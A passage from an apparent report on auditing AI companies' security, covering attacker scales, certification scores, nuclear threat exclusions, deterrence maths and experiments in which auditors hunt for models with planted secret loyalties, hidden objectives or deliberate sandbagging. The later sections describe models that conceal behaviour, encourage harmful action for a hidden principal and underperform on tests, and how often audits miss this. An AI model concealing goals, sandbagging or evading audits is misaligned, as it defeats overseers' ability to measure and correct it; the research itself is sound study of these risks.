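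Limiting outgoing data does little to protect ideas, because a researcher can explain a valuable one in conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal lists of who may know what, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption, so that even a planted employee should reach only one area. The burden on staff also grows with each level, and ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of publications and mandatory holidays, during which irregularities may come to light.

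Experts rated several attacks on ideas as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, social engineering and risks from former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because the company makes a mistake, so an attacker's budget is a poor guide to the risk.

A company may also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. If an audit report lists "level 4" without naming the asset, readers could think the company's research is much better protected than it is.

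### No ladder for tampering

Both RAND scales deal with theft. An attacker might instead change a model, for instance by planting training data that makes it behave badly when it sees a certain phrase. RAND explicitly leaves out protection of a model's integrity and availability, and omits data poisoning from its list of attack vectors because it is seldom part of a theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include data poisoning, but only as a way to smuggle insights out.

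Thiergart and colleagues go further and aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but their standard covers only the top level. A company that wants to show it could stop a criminal gang from tampering with its model has no equivalent of SL3 to cite.

The theft levels don't adequately measure protection against sabotage. Some of their measures, such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, would also hinder sabotage. But a limit that keeps terabytes of data from being taken out doesn't prevent someone from adding a few poisoned documents. A customer who knows that a company's weights are secure at SL4 therefore still knows little about whether a disgruntled engineer could have altered them.

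### How Common Criteria scores an attack

RAND rates whole classes of attacker, while the Common Criteria also score individual attacks on a product. Under the Common Criteria's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them as an attacker with a given attack potential would. Vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product must resist attackers with Basic attack potential at the first two levels, Enhanced-Basic at the third, Moderate at the fourth and High at the fifth.

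Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it needs. The points shown here come from the manual's previous edition, version 3.1 of 2017. Some new evaluations can start under version 3.1 until the end of 2026, according to a timetable from the testing company atsec (2024).

| Factor | Points | Worked example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months | Three weeks | 4 |
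| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | A manual available only under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | A few hours with the device | 1 |
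| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built types | A laptop | 0 |
| Total | | | 14 |

The example is a hypothetical device that stores the encryption keys for a company's model weights. Under version 3.1, an attack that scores 0 to 9 needs Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. The attack on this device scores 14, so it needs Moderate potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack, the device meets AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4. If the attack had scored 13, the device would have failed AVA_VAN.3 as well.

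At AVA_VAN.3 the device passes even though the evaluators know how to break it. They record the flaw as a "residual vulnerability", meaning one that only a stronger attacker could exploit. They could also have missed it, because the manual does not require them to test for attacks beyond the chosen level. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, repeats this rule.

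Assumptions can also shorten the list of attacks. If the product's documents state that only authorised people can reach the device, evaluators may treat physical tampering as impossible and not test for it. Evaluations also typically assume that administrators always follow the rules, according to a definition in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). A high AVA_VAN level may therefore give no protection against the insider whom RAND places at OC3.

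### What "high" means in European law

The EU Cybersecurity Act has three levels and describes attackers in words. "Basic" is meant to minimise known basic risks and mentions no attacker. "Substantial" adds attacks by actors "with limited skills and resources", and "high" is aimed at state-of-the-art attacks by actors with significant skills and resources. Higher levels also require more work from the evaluator, who must at least review the documentation at the basic level, also check for publicly known flaws and test the security functions at the substantial level, and attempt to break in at the high level.

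The Act does not define how much skill or money counts as significant. The EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria (Implementing Regulation 2024/482) sets a threshold by assigning AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 to the substantial level and AVA_VAN.3 and above to the high level.

Under that rule, the device in the example could qualify for a "high" certificate, although one expert with a laptop could break it in three weeks. Another product with the same label might have passed AVA_VAN.5 and be able to resist attacks that take several specialists many months. A buyer who worries about a foreign intelligence service needs to check the AVA_VAN number, because the legal label covers both products.

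### When attacks get cheaper

A scale fixed in dollars and staff becomes less accurate when attacks get cheaper. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

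On RAND's scale, one person working for a few days looks like OC1 or OC2. The cost is ten times the OC2 budget and a tenth of the OC3 budget, so the same work would fit within the OC2 budget if it became ten times cheaper. The case shows that head count and working time have become poor measures of what an attacker can do. It does not show that small-time criminals can now break encryption, because nobody had deployed HAWK and halving a key's strength does not by itself let anyone steal a model.

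The definition of OC2 would stay the same, but the measures on the SL2 list might no longer stop an OC2 attacker. For example, access to a large stock of unknown software flaws scores 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3. If AI raised the OC2 score to 3, RAND's rule would move the matching defences down from SL3 to SL2. A company with an old SL2 report would then fall below SL2 without having changed anything.

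RAND's 2024 scores describe feasibility at the time, and RAND warned that seven of the attack vectors could change very rapidly. These include social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI, but not weaknesses in encryption. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five attacker classes unchanged in 2026 and based their new ratings largely on a workshop held in May 2025.

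Budgets were an uncertain measure of an attacker's strength even before AI. A state that has already built a hacking tool can reuse it for far less than it cost to develop, so RAND cautions against judging such attackers by the full price of an attack. In the OC5 definition, the phrase "years ahead of the public state of the art" remains useful for longer than the billion-dollar figure, because the standard it sets rises as public knowledge advances.

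Points for effort also become outdated, though in a different way. If an AI system finds the flaw in the example device within a day, and its user is proficient but not an expert, time falls from 4 points to 0 and expertise from 6 to 3. The total drops from 14 to 7, so the device fails every level from AVA_VAN.1 up. The points still measure effort correctly, but a certificate based on the old total understates the current danger.

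The Swedish body asks evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more pass before they finish their final report. This second search catches newly published flaws before certification, but it doesn't show whether unpublished flaws have become cheaper to find. A level would be easier to interpret years later if the certificate included the date of the attack estimates and the prices they were based on.

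### Putting effort and attacker together

The AALs give the cost of an audit but don't specify an outside attacker, while RAND specifies the attacker's budget but not what it would cost to verify a level.

Product certification comes closer to stating both the attacker's strength and the evaluators' effort. CEN/CENELEC's *EN 17640:2022* (2022), the European standards bodies' method for evaluating digital products, fixes the evaluators' time and workload in advance and is meant for all three assurance levels of the EU Cybersecurity Act. It also defines the skills evaluators need and includes a way to calculate attack potential. An AI scheme could similarly state, for example, that a team of four spent 60 working days testing a company's defences against OC3.

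The Common Criteria vary both the evaluator's work and the attacker's strength within one series of levels. From AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator does more work but the attacker's strength stays at Basic. The attacker's strength rises from Moderate to High between AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, while the evaluator's tasks stay almost the same. A higher level can therefore mean a more careful search or a stronger attacker, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

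The table below treats the two separately. It rates how much a clean result should reassure a reader who fears the attacker in each column, assuming the auditee is honest and the auditor tested against that attacker. The ratings are rough judgments. The table also shows where the two imaginary audits from the start of the report belong.

| Auditor's effort | Amateur (OC1) | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
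|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks, with documents and interviews | Some: obvious gaps would probably show | Little: nobody has tested what staff can actually do | Almost none: the three-week audit belongs here |
| Months, with sampled records and attempted break-ins | Strong: the fourteen-month audit belongs here | Moderate, if some testers start with an employee's access | Little: the testers lack a state's tools and time |
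| Continuous, with full access and repeated attacks | Very strong, but probably more than the threat justifies | Strong, while the estimates of attack costs remain current | Limited: the attacker may use methods that no tester knows |

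## Why schemes exclude threats, and when theory says the exclusion is sound

None of the audits in that table gives much assurance against a top-priority state operation, and the simplest response is to exclude such attackers from the scope. Standards writers give four main reasons for excluding a threat: covering it would cost too much, auditors could not test for it, the relevant information is secret, or defending against it is a government's job. A dispute over two nuclear reactors in Florida involved all four reasons and set a clear precedent for excluding hostile states.

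### The nuclear precedent

In 1966 the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, wanted the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, to consider a bombing attack from Cuba. He said the question was how likely an attack was between 1970 and 2011, when the utility expected the reactors to run, not how likely one looked in 1967.

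The regulator refused to consider the point, and in September 1967 it made the refusal a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13. The current text, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, does not require licence applicants to provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against an enemy's attacks, including sabotage. The enemy may be "a foreign government or other person", in the words of a parallel rule in newer reactor regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces.

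Siegel lost in the D.C. Circuit, whose 1968 opinion in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* records the regulator's reasons for excluding enemy attacks. The regulator said that nobody could accurately predict how an enemy would attack or design a civilian plant to withstand it, and that the country had always left such defence to the military and shared the burden among all citizens. Much of the relevant information was also classified, and the regulator did not want to discuss the rest in public hearings. The judges understood the regulator to have decided, in effect, that making every applicant prove its plant safe from foreign enemies would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They held that Congress had given it the authority to decide that.

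Under the court's ruling, an applicant still had to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity". The nuclear rule therefore excludes a hostile state but keeps the dishonest operator in scope, whereas AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Even if the nuclear rule is cited to justify leaving states out of an AI audit, it does not support trusting the company.

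### Where the guards' job ends

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulator's work, also defines the attackers that plants do have to stop. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007) tightened that definition after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Plants must defend with high assurance against several groups entering at different points, attackers who are willing to die or have help from insiders, attacks by water, and cyberattacks. The limit is the largest adversary that a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against. Guards can generally use only weapons available to civilians, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to include attackers who could be stopped only with military weapons.

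This limit depends on what the defender can counter, so a weapon that guards cannot counter falls outside the requirement even if terrorists acquire it and are likely to use it. Several commenters on the rule suspected that cost was the real reason for the limit. The NRC replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had not done so. Others wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The NRC answered that one official report had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while conceding that the FBI had counted a single act by four teams.

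The rule's one feature worth copying is that it defines attackers by what they can do, regardless of who sponsors them. This is useful because an auditor can test whether a defence stops ten people with explosives, but can't test whether it stops "an enemy of the state".

Excluding an attacker because the government will deal with it makes sense only if the government can arrive in time. In Physics Today's *Are US reactors vulnerable to terrorists*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman disputes that it can. He says terrorists could cause a meltdown within minutes, while a police SWAT team would take an hour and a half to arrive. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, dismissed the report behind his criticism, *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack* (Kirkham and Kuperman, 2013), as the work of a graduate research assistant, which does not address the point about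 timing.

It is also unclear who would come to a plant's defence. The NRC says that operators, police and the military share this duty, but it considers a fixed boundary between their roles "neither possible nor desirable". It cannot order troops to a plant. The Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* criticised a review begun after 2001 for leaving the roles of police and the military unsettled and having no deadlines.

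The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) excludes a strike by a large commercial aircraft from the events that a plant's design must fully withstand, but requires designers of new reactors to take its effects into account. An AI audit could treat a state attacker in the same way. The auditor would describe what such an attacker could probably reach, without certifying that the defences would hold.

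The argument over the limit continues. In June 2026 the NRC proposed changing its plant security rule, and the Union of Concerned Scientists said the change would "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists, according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). Lyman (2026) made the complaint in the title of a post on the group's blog, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*.

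The nuclear reasoning only partly applies to AI. The NRC says the 1967 rule was mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, and an air force can try to intercept a bomber. State hackers who want model weights may use the same stolen passwords as criminals and may go undetected until the weights are gone. They also operate in peacetime, and RAND assumes in its attacker scale that a top cyber power can run more than 100 serious operations a year.

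Governments could take on part of the work. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organising AI security, drawing on seven American compliance regimes, including the nuclear one. Government-enforced standards had the best chance of protecting AI companies against states, but would also burden industry the most. Industry-run certification would probably have looser requirements, because strict ones would deter companies from joining. The paper also suggests giving AI developers access to the government's own penetration testers and staff vetting. Where a government supplies such help, an auditor can reasonably leave part of the defence to it, but otherwise excluding the threat leaves nobody to defend against it.

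### Secret threats and untestable ones

The NRC publishes only a general description of the attackers. Restricted documents specify their number, weapons and explosives, and the NRC showed drafts of these documents to the industry's representative and the states of New Jersey and Illinois. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. The NRC replied that the public text described the attacks in reasonable detail, and that people had managed to comment on the number of attackers without seeing the documents.

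An AI auditor could draw the same line by publicly naming the class of attacker it excluded and keeping the weaknesses confidential. The need for secrecy justifies withholding those details, but it is a poor reason to hide that an exclusion exists, because a foreign intelligence service may well find out what the auditors skipped, while an ordinary customer has only the report to go on.

The problem is harder between states, because the openness needed to prove compliance may make a country less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They think a few years of serious work could ease it, for example through a data centre that both sides have verified and that checks confidential data without revealing it. If they are right, auditors could cover some threats that they now exclude on grounds of secrecy.

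An auditor may be unable to test for a threat because nobody knows how, or only because that auditor lacks the means. Brundage and colleagues exclude wholly new ways of cheating even at AAL-4, and it is hard to see how anyone could test for those. But when an AAL-1 auditor cannot look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, the company could grant that access tomorrow. Either way, excluding the threat is more honest than running a token test. If the company created the obstacle, though, a reader should treat the exclusion as the company's choice.

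### What the cost argument leaves out

Simple arithmetic can test whether an excluded threat is small enough to ignore. In the invented example below, an audit covers hobbyists and criminals who might steal an AI company's model weights, but excludes foreign intelligence services. The chance of an attempt is measured over one year.

| Attacker | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Loss if it succeeds | Expected loss |
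|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 30% | 2% | $10 million | $60,000 |
| Criminal gang | 5% | 10% | $100 million | $500,000 |
| Foreign intelligence service (excluded) | 1% | 60% | $10 billion | $60 million |

Each expected loss is the product of the three numbers before it. The excluded intelligence service accounts for about 99% of the total, although it is by far the least likely to try. Reducing its chance of success from 60% to 59% would save $1 million a year, more than the $560,000 saved by stopping every hobbyist and every criminal.

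Nobody knows the chance of a state attack with much precision, but even if an attempt were a hundred times less likely than assumed, the intelligence service would still account for just over half of the expected loss.

The exclusion could still be right. If no affordable defence lowers the 60%, money spent on one is wasted. A defence that lowered it to 50% would be worth $10 million a year, which is more than the several million that an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit might cost, though the defence itself would also cost money. A sound cost argument therefore has to compare the cost of covering a threat with the loss that covering it would prevent, rather than cite only the rarity of the threat or the expense of the audit.

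It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the company would bear only $50 million of the $10 billion loss, and the public would bear the rest. The company's own expected loss from the intelligence service is then $300,000 a year, less than its expected loss from criminals. Leaving the service out of the audit therefore looks sensible to the company, though it looks reckless once the public's losses are counted. This is one reason to be wary when the company being audited chooses the scope.

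### Attackers can choose the excluded route

In these figures, each attacker's chance of success is fixed, but an attacker who knows the audit's scope can change it by choosing a different route. Suppose a thief can steal a company's model weights by any of ten routes. Attacks succeed 5% of the time on each of the nine audited routes and 50% of the time on the excluded one. A thief who chose a route at random would succeed 9.5% of the time. A thief who has read the scope takes the excluded route and succeeds 50% of the time. If the company then halves the risk on all nine audited routes, the first thief's chance falls to 7.25%, but the second's stays at 50%.

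Accidents, such as a disk failing or an engineer mistyping a setting, behave like the random attacks because they don't target the parts of the company that an auditor left out. The company might take less care of areas that nobody inspects, but that effect is indirect. For accidents, a reader can therefore judge an exclusion by its size, whereas a strategic attacker may need only a small gap in the scope.

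Some exclusions are safe even against a strategic attacker, who may not know about the gap, may lack the means to use it, or may have an easier way in. RAND's experts rated social engineering far more likely to work than a military takeover, even for the strongest states. A state that can trick an employee has little reason to use military force, so an audit of theft can exclude military takeover with little added risk. If the company later made its staff almost impossible to trick, the threat of a military takeover would matter more.

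A fixed list of threats handles such shifts badly. In a conference talk on reactor security, Kuperman and Kirkham (2013) included game theory among the alternatives to the fixed design basis threat. Game theory treats the attacker's choice as a response to the defender's.

A company that wants to deceive its auditor can exploit an exclusion even more easily than a thief can, because it usually negotiates the audit's scope and can move a problematic system outside it. A sandbagging model can exploit an exclusion only if it can detect when it isn't being tested.

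### What a pass is worth against a deceiver

As a second invented example, suppose one AI company in ten has a serious safety fault. Companies without a fault pass the audit 95% of the time and fail the other 5% because of false alarms. Companies with a careless fault pass only 20% of the time, because the auditors usually find it.

If all the faults are careless, the chance that a company has one after a pass is (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95), or about 2%. If instead every company with a fault knows about it and hides it well enough to pass 95% of the time, the chance is (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.95), or exactly 10%, the same as before the audit.

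A second independent pass in an audit of the same kind would lower the risk from careless faults to about 0.5%, but the risk from deceivers would still be 10% after a hundred such passes. To halve that risk with one audit, the auditors would have to fail deceivers about 55% of the time. If deceivers prepared so thoroughly that they passed more often than honest companies, a pass would slightly raise the estimated risk from deceivers.

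Whether it is sound to assume good faith therefore depends on whether companies' faults come mostly from haste and ignorance or from deceit.

### When imperfect detection deters

Both examples treat the number of attackers or deceivers as fixed. But the prospect of an audit might deter some companies from cheating, even if the audit would not catch every cheat. Cryptographers have formalized this idea.

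Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties who want to compute something together without showing each other their private data. Cryptographers had mostly designed for two kinds of opponent: semi-honest parties, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious parties, who may do anything. Protection against malicious parties is strong but often too slow to use, and the faster protection against semi-honest parties is weak. Aumann and Lindell add covert adversaries, who are willing to cheat but do not want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats.

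Their definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. In one method, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. Someone who tampers with one of three copies escapes this check only if that copy is left unopened, which happens a third of the time. With a further safeguard for the inputs, three copies give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten give about 0.9. The three-copy version is slower than the semi-honest protocol by only a constant factor.

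Aumann and Lindell note that a cheat may weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit. As a formula, cheating does not pay if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a failed safety test and lose $200 million if someone exposed it. Hiding the test then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If exposure also cancels the gain, the threshold falls to 20%, because the company keeps the $50 million only when it isn't caught. Aumann and Lindell have a stricter version of their definition in which a caught cheat learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting a caught bank robber keep the money.

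In the earlier Bayes example, deterrence can substantially lower the risk that remains after a pass. Without deterrence, an audit that caught half of the deceivers would lower the risk from 10% to about 5.5%. If the prospect of that audit also persuaded three quarters of the would-be deceivers to fix their faults, the risk after a pass would be only about 1.3%.

This is a strong argument for accepting imperfect audits, but not for excluding a threat altogether. If nobody ever checks for one kind of cheating, the chance of detecting it is zero, so no penalty will deter it. An auditor with little time could do better by keeping every area in scope and checking a few at random without notice. A complete exclusion can still be compatible with deterrence if someone else, such as a whistleblower or a regulator, might expose the cheating.

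A deceiver who is caught must also face a real penalty. In the Bayes example, sound companies and deceivers both fail 5% of the time, so a failure would not be evidence of deception, and a deceiver could blame a false alarm. In the basic covert model, even an honest party that is sure it has caught a cheat has no way to convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes a version that gives the honest party a certificate it can publish, which nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. *Calling Out Cheaters* argues in its abstract that public humiliation or legal action would deter far more than private detection, so a small deterrence factor would be enough. The equivalent in an AI audit would be signed records that an outsider can check.

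How well deterrence works depends on the adversary. A company with a reputation and a share price has much to lose from being caught, while a foreign intelligence service may lose little and would still have the weights. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for a sandbagging model. Aumann and Lindell's guarantee also allows cheating to succeed, so it is a poor fit for irreversible harms, where a $200 million penalty would not recover a $10 billion loss.

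### The weakest link

An auditor may be strong against some kinds of cheating and weak against others, so a scheme that gives one overall grade needs a rule for combining separate grades. The protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives an audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls and pays the auditor, how much AI technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets an overall grade of 0 if it uses the company's own AI model to read logs that the system wrote about itself.

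The argument for using the lowest grade instead of an average is that an adversary can choose where to attack and needs to succeed in only one place. An auditor under the company's control will sign anything, an auditor that uses the same model as the company tends to miss what the company missed, and forged evidence can support any conclusion. An average would therefore overstate how well the audit is protected.

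The paper illustrates this with a numerical model of an AI agent that checks a company's purchases. The model includes four possible faults: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice, a log that an operator has rewritten, and secret coordination between the audited agent and an auditing agent. For each fault, the model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches what the agent missed by the chance that the auditor reports it. The result is zero if the evidence could not show the fault.

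| Audit | Overall grade | Average over the four faults | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same AI model family, ordinary logs | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same AI model family, tamper-evident records | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, records from verified hardware | 1 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
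| External firm, different technology, records from verified hardware | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

The regulator's auditor finds almost half of the four faults on average, but never catches an adversary who rewrites the logs. The average would be the right measure if the faults happened by accident and equally often, but only the worst case matters when an adversary chooses the fault.

The model also shows how much a result can depend on one exclusion. Its four faults do not include records that someone fabricated before the system locked them. With this fault added and the audit unchanged, the worst-case detection rate is zero for 52 of the 64 possible combinations of grades. These include the suggested minimum for high-risk systems, which scored 45.8% before the fault was added.

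The evidence for the minimum rule is weaker than the argument suggests. Across the 64 combinations of grades, averaging overrated the audit in 92% of cases, taking the minimum in 27%, and multiplying in 16%, though multiplying underrated it more often. The paper keeps the minimum partly because it is easy to read and points to the weakest part of the audit. But the minimum also hides large differences between audits, since those with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case. The paper therefore recommends that reports publish all three grades.

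All these percentages follow from assumed values, and nobody has tested them on a real agent. For example, the internal team with ordinary logs finds 5.9% of the faults it can see at all, but other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything human auditors might find themselves. The minimum rule assumes that a score of 2 for the auditor's independence means about as much as a 2 for the evidence, which nobody has established. The protocol relies on companies to disclose truthfully which technology they use, so it still assumes a form of good faith.

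High grades also don't measure how much the evidence covers. A company that applied the protocol to its own register of 3,413 web addresses had to set aside 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, its tool had stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. A record of a partial reading can still be authentic and tamper-proof. Under the protocol, auditors should therefore state, for every important record, whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what they excluded and why. Without that statement, they may not use the record to draw conclusions about anything beyond what they observed.

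## Experiments in which the adversary exceeds the audit's assumptions

Other researchers have measured detection rates rather than assuming them. They give auditors an AI model with a known hidden behaviour and count how often the auditors find it. In most of these experiments, the adversary is the model together with whoever made it conceal something, who could be an outside attacker, an insider or the company under audit. In the work on secure hardware, the adversary is whoever controls the computers on which an audit runs.

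### Searching for a secret loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of one person or group, called its principal, while appearing to work normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied such models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using a particular politician as the principal. In test conversations where a user with extreme views wanted to help that politician, the models encouraged harmful action about 70% of the time. They did so at most 2.5% of the time in similar conversations without the extreme views or about another politician, so ordinary use would reveal very little.

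The auditors had only black-box access, and their prior knowledge varied across five levels. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, such as asking the model outright or writing the opening of its answer and letting it continue. They collected 150 responses per model and level, and checked by hand every response that an AI judge had flagged. The table gives the share of responses that revealed the loyalty.

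| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2: models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 3: level 2, plus what triggers the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: level 2, plus who the principal is | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5: both the trigger and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

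The same techniques produced no false detections on the original models, which had no secret loyalty. Zero detections in 150 responses is still consistent with a false-detection rate of up to about 2%.

An auditor with API access and no particular suspicion is at level 1 or 2, so a clean result from these techniques should barely change a reader's estimate. Even auditors who knew the trigger found nothing, presumably because the behaviour also depends on which politician is involved, and there are many possibilities.

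Level 4 is more promising than it looks, because the rates are per response. An auditor who sent all 150 prompts would have received between five and nine genuine disclosures from each model, but would have had difficulty recognising them. Across all the models and levels, only 71 of the 106 responses that the AI judge flagged as disclosures were genuine, although the judge had an exact description of what to look for.

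Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model questions another over many turns. At levels 1 to 4, its scores barely separated the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, the three loyal models showed the behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of their 20 conversations each, but the smallest original model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore needs a clean version of the model for comparison, which a company may be unable or unwilling to supply.

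Testing every plausible principal with every plausible trigger would take 200,000 conversations if there were 200 principals, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair. Lamerton and Roger consider a full search too expensive and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. An audit could, for example, test for loyalty to the company's founders, its largest investors and its home government. A report that found no sign of loyalty to 20 named principals would be narrower than one that found no hidden objectives, but probably more useful.

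Access to the training data also helped. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one in eight conversations came from the harmful set, five of the seven with the top rating were from that set. When one in 32 did, one of the three with the top rating was. These numbers are tiny, but finding one harmful conversation is enough to start an investigation. A sample of this size would usually miss rarer material. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the sample would include a harmful one about 1% of the time. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might make the data look innocent.

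The loyalty in this study was unusually narrow, which partly explains the low detection rates. In three further models, trained on data with a smaller share of harmful examples, the behaviour appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations. Behaviour this rare is hard to detect, but also less useful to whoever planted the loyalty.

### Games between two teams

The auditors in that study followed fixed procedures. In an auditing game, one team prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing what the first team did, so the auditors can change their approach as they learn more.

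In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game using a model with a hidden objective. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. This fits the assumption behind the AALs that access matters, although one team's failure is weak evidence.

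*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a later game in which greater access helped the auditors much less. Each team had three or four people, from organisations that included the UK AI Security Institute. The auditors received the weights of five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on at least one test.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples per test. They then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

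| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on most of its tests.

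The auditors had done better in a 40-hour trial game against simpler models. Reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked in that game, although the auditors missed one sandbagging model. The same techniques failed once the other team seriously tried to defeat them. In the final game, the auditors also mistook odd but harmless habits of the honest models, such as switching languages, for signs of concealment.

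Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in the final game. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed only afterwards that it worked there. The training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do could still report the higher score. The training requires permission that ordinary API access does not always include.

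Taylor and colleagues warn against generalizing from the game's detection rates, because it involved only one auditing team and ten models, counting the trial. The rules also helped the auditors by barring the other team from training models specifically to defeat detectors that read the models' internal activity, a restriction that a dishonest company would not face.

### Better tools against better concealment

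Automated auditors can repeat such tests many times. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

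With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The models' skill at concealment made a larger difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Against the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

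An auditor could therefore test a tool carefully on models that conceal badly, report its success rate truthfully, and still almost certainly fail on a model that conceals well. Sheshadri and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future frontier systems will resemble.

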